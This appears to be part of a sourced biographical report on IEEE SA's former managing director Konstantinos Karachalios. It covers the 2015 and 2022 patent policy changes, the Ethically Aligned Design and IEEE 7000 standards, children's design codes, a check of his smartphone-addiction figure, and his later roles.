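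Emily Luken and James Tierney, who supported the 2015 policy, objected to this. In *IEEE's Efforts to Placate its Adversaries By Making Minor Changes*, they described the changes as modest in substance but feared that the uncertainty would invite abuse. A law scholar writing in Comparative Patent Remedies, in *IEEE Amends Its Patent Policy, Effective January 1* (2022), was more sympathetic. He had favoured the limits on court orders in 2015, but in retrospect he could see how the wait for an appeal "may have gone too far". That seems fair, because the long wait gave users more reason to delay than any other part of the old policy, and IEEE could remove it without giving up its definition of a reasonable rate.

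### Karachalios's defence of the policy

Karachalios publicly advocated clearer rules. In September 2013, a month after the first draft appeared, *Patents and standards* (Pecarz, 2013) drew attention to an interview Karachalios had given to the EPO on the subject. After the policy changed, he defended it in an article, *Current patent policies are 'houses without foundations in regions of earthquake risk'*, arguing that standards bodies rested their whole policies on a promise of reasonable terms but left "reasonable" vague or undefined. He wanted patent owners to be rewarded fairly, but "not for appropriating for themselves the entire network effect of a standard".

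Karachalios called the policy "a rather cautious and modest step" and IEEE a neutral body. Patent owners who had just lost three contested votes would have disagreed with both descriptions. He also called better co-operation with patent offices urgent, continuing the talks he had joined at the EPO. In 2010, while he still worked there, IEEE and the EPO had signed the first agreement between a standards body and a patent office.

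He returned to the subject at WIPO in Geneva on 19 October 2023. According to WIPO's summary, he said that a decade of reform had produced a "consensus-based" definition of "reasonable". That was a generous description of the 2014 votes, though the governors kept the definition in 2022 without objection. He also claimed a "mathematically precise" definition of discrimination, the refusal to license someone who uses the standard, whatever the price. This was his interpretation of the bylaws, which contain no such definition but require owners to offer licences to an unlimited number of applicants on terms "demonstrably free of any unfair discrimination".

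His position on court orders had also changed. In the article, he had listed the policy's new limits on them among its improvements. In Geneva, he said they were outside the mandate of standards bodies and should be left to the patent system, although IEEE's policy still restricted them. He still thought them unsuitable for information technology, where companies build on one another's work, and better suited to fields such as pharmaceuticals.

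Christian Loyau, ETSI's legal director, was less worried. He told the same meeting that FRAND was vague but generally worked, because most companies reached agreements and only a few disputes made headlines. The two men agreed more on patent quality. Karachalios repeated that examiners needed the records of standards meetings, and warned that several firms might apply for patents on the same idea after discussing it there. ETSI already gave the EPO all its working groups' minutes and documents, but Karachalios said that no other major patent office used such material systematically. He proposed that WIPO bring together the five largest offices to build a shared archive of standards documents.

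## Technology ethics, departure in 2023 and later roles

At IEEE SA, Karachalios argued that technology is not neutral and that the people who build it share responsibility for its effects. In the abstract of his talk on leadership from about 2024, he wrote that engineers and scientists "cannot pretend anymore that we have nothing to do with the outcome".

He was arguing against the familiar view that a tool is neither good nor bad and that only its user is responsible. That view is hard to defend for something like a video app, because its engineers decide whether the next video starts by itself, and may choose by testing which option keeps people watching longest. Users can still close the app, but the engineers have made that less likely. Blame is harder to assign, because an engineer may have no influence over the company's business model, and sharing responsibility among everyone may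 leave nobody accountable.

Karachalios wanted engineers who understood the problems to work with legislators and regulators, not to offer "symbolic repentance". He worried most that platforms were dividing citizens into hostile "tribes", which he thought could destroy democracy, and that children could not put down their phones.

### Ethically Aligned Design

In April 2016 IEEE SA started a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. John C. Havens, a writer on technology and well-being, ran it as executive director, and the roboticist Raja Chatila chaired it. Its volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE's guidance on the subject, in three versions:

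- December 2016: a first draft for public comment
- December 2017: a longer second draft
- March 2019: the finished text, which IEEE called the "first edition"

The 2019 version has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence.

Karachalios acted mainly as a sponsor and advocate. Carnegie Council's biography credits him with championing social and ethical questions on IEEE's Management Council, which is plausible, since the initiative depended on support from the staff he headed. It also describes IEEE as "becoming the place to go" for debate about ethics in the design of autonomous systems. That claim is harder to accept, because governments, companies and other international bodies were publishing their own principles in the same years. Carnegie Council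 also had a connection to Karachalios, who had sat on the advisory board of its programme on AI and equality.

### From principles to standards

A common objection to such documents is that they are not binding, so a company can endorse transparency and then disclose nothing. Karachalios accepted the point, and his biography describes his aim as moving "from principles and good intentions" to methods that people could apply. IEEE SA therefore began a series of standards projects, numbered from 7000, alongside the guidance.

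The first in the series, IEEE 7000, appeared in 2021. Ali Hessami, a systems safety engineer, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while a product is still being designed. For a doorbell with a camera, the process could go like this:

1. The team describes how people will use the doorbell and who else it will affect, such as neighbours and delivery drivers.
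2. It asks these people, or others who can speak for them, what matters to them. It considers likely benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and duties. Neighbours will probably mention privacy.
3. It turns each important value into a requirement that engineers can test, for example that the camera must not record the house across the street.
4. It looks for ways the design could fail to meet the requirement and changes the design to reduce the risk. The camera might black out part of the picture before storing it.

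Throughout, the team keeps a record of its decisions and explains them to the people affected.

The standard does not specify which value should take priority. A company could follow every step and still decide that recording the street is worth the loss of privacy. But it would have a written record of that choice, which an auditor or a customer could challenge. The record can also show who made the decision and why, which partly addresses the problem of shared responsibility.

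IEEE 7001, written by the roboticist Alan Winfield's group, is easier to check against a finished product. It defines levels of transparency for different people, including users and accident investigators, so a buyer can ask for a robot that meets a given level and then test whether it does.

Other projects took much longer. In December 2023 the Standards Board extended the deadline for a standard on "nudging", the use of design to steer people's behaviour, to the end of 2025, according to minutes from IEEE SA (2023). In March 2024, after Karachalios had left, the board approved a project on AI companions that imitate empathy, according to draft minutes from IEEE SA (2024).

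At the same March meeting, some members wanted to discuss how standards development relates to neighbouring fields such as the social sciences. The board voted 11 to 10, with two abstentions, against adding the item to its agenda. The vote suggests that Karachalios's interest in social questions was still a controversial part of the board's business, though members may simply have wanted a shorter meeting.

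The evidence of adoption is mixed. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022, and IEEE made its AI ethics standards free to read in 2023. In early 2025 it published IEEE 7003, on bias in algorithms. None of this shows how many companies use the standards. A standard becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. For its AI Act, the European Union chose instead to use standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. Once the EU has formally cited one of these, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a benefit that following IEEE 7000 does not bring.

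### Design codes for children

Karachalios's argument had more success in law where children were concerned. An age-appropriate design code is a set of legal rules on how online services likely to be used by children must treat them and their data. It might require a service to keep a child's location private unless the child chooses to share it, for example. Karachalios's biography credits his efforts with contributing to the passage of such codes in four places:

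| Place | Main rules | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A 2018 law required the data protection regulator to write a code, which took effect in September 2020 | Companies had until September 2021 to comply |
| California | Governor signed the act in September 2022 | Federal judge blocked it in 2023 and, after an appeal, again in March 2025 |
| Maryland | Governor signed the act in May 2024 | Took effect in October 2024; the trade group NetChoice sued in February 2025 |
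| Indonesia | A 2024 amendment to the law on electronic information added duties to protect children | Government issued detailed rules in March 2025 |

The claim is weakest for the United Kingdom. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, led the campaign that put the code into the 2018 law. She also founded the 5Rights Foundation, a charity for children's rights online. IEEE SA based its standard for children's services, IEEE 2089, on the charity's principles and published it in November 2021, after British companies had to comply with the code. At least in its published standards, IEEE SA was therefore following the British campaign.

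The standard could have helped with the later laws, because it gave legislators an engineering document to cite when companies said that child-friendly design was impractical. But California's legislators modelled their act on the British code, and 5Rights was among the act's sponsors. Karachalios may well have spoken to officials and supported the campaigns. That would justify saying that he "contributed" to the laws, but not that they depended on him.

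The California act also shows the limits of his hope that law would make principles binding. NetChoice, which represents large internet companies, argued that the act violated free speech rights. The act required companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that this part was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on lawful content and act on them. The court sent the rest of the act back to the lower court, which blocked the whole act in March 2025. Rules about data and default settings may be easier to defend than rules about content, although the March order blocked both.

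IEEE SA's work on children also continued after his tenure. At the March 2024 meeting, the board approved a standard for checking users' ages online. It also began projects on the terms and conditions that children encounter online and on child safety in generative AI, according to IEEE SA.

### How many children are addicted to smartphones?

In a passage about smartphone screens in his 2024 abstract, Karachalios wrote that more than 20 per cent of children are "clinically addicted". He gave no source. The number resembles a published result, but "clinically" overstates it.

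*Prevalence of problematic smartphone usage and associated mental health outcomes amongst children and young people* (Sohn et al., 2019) combined 41 studies with about 42,000 participants. The median study found problematic use in roughly 23 per cent of its participants. Participants filled in questionnaires about, for example, whether they felt anxious without their phone or had tried and failed to use it less. Researchers counted everyone above a certain score, so a stricter threshold would have produced a lower figure. Many participants were young adults, not children.

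The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but not smartphone addiction, so there is no agreed clinical test for it and a high score is not a diagnosis. The organisation's European office reported in 2024 that 11 per cent of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use, up from 7 per cent four years before. That survey covered only social media, but it shows how much the figure depends on the definition. Karachalios could accurately have said that about a fifth of young people report problematic smartphone use in surveys, which would still have supported his case for better design.

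### Departure and succession

The Standards Board met in New Brunswick, New Jersey, on 6 December 2023, with Karachalios as its secretary for the last time. He reviewed the previous ten years for the members, organising the review around strategic goals that IEEE SA had set in about 2013. The board then gave him its Award of Distinction by acclamation for his "support and guidance" as managing director from 2012 to 2023. The IEEE SA minutes do not record why he left.

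The committee that reviews the association's finished standards reported that it had recommended a record number for approval in 2023, the year he left. Volunteers write the standards, so this is only indirect evidence of how well he ran the staff.

Alpesh Shah, who had attended the December meeting as a member of staff, probably succeeded Karachalios as managing director. The draft minutes of March 2024 list Shah as the board's secretary, and IEEE SA's *The Standards Board (SASB)* still lists him in that position for 2026. Karachalios had been secretary while managing director, but other staff can also hold the position, so these listings do not prove that Shah succeeded him.

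### Later roles and the trust challenge

After leaving, Karachalios became strategic adviser to IEEE's executive director and chair of the Resilient Futures Consortium. IEEE's *Live-stream Event on Sunday, 19 May 2024* (2024) lists him in a session with the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, on what Greece had learned from moving public services online. Little public evidence shows what he did in 2025 and 2026 or whether he still held either post.

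The consortium's first project, according to his biography, was a "global challenge" on trust in generative AI, due to start in late 2024. The idea grew out of a December 2022 ministerial meeting at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD's *Rebuilding digital trust in the age of AI*. By July 2023 the organisers had a flyer, the OECD's *Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2023), in which they promised to make governments, organisations and individuals more resilient to synthetic content.

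The organisers planned an open competition in which teams would propose and test ways to counter disinformation. A jury would judge them, and sponsors would pay for prizes and running costs. The organisers hoped to find out which methods work and spread them. OECD's *Call for Partners* names the non-profit AI Commons and the German engineering association VDE as the first design partners, later joined by IEEE SA, UNESCO and others. It does not mention the Resilient Futures Consortium, so Karachalios's clearest connection to the competition is through IEEE SA, which he still led in 2023.

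It is unclear whether the competition ever opened. AI Commons' *Trust in the age of Generative AI* promised an announcement in 2024. That November the OECD hosted a conference on digital trust in Paris, where the competition had a 20-minute session near the end of the day. Karachalios was not among the listed speakers, and the agenda in OECD's *The Digital Trust Convention* lists no competing teams. A year later the organisers planned to discuss the "next phase" of what they now called the Digital Trust Challenge, which suggests they thought an earlier one had taken place, but they did not say what it had produced.

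In *What would an AI system have to demonstrate to be trusted?*, AI Commons has since described a "Global Trust Challenge" with a different purpose, which is to work out what evidence an AI system should provide before a hospital, newsroom or government agency relies on it. The plans include model contract terms that would let buyers demand this evidence, which is close to Karachalios's view that principles need to become enforceable. But the organisation was still looking for partners and named no participants or results.
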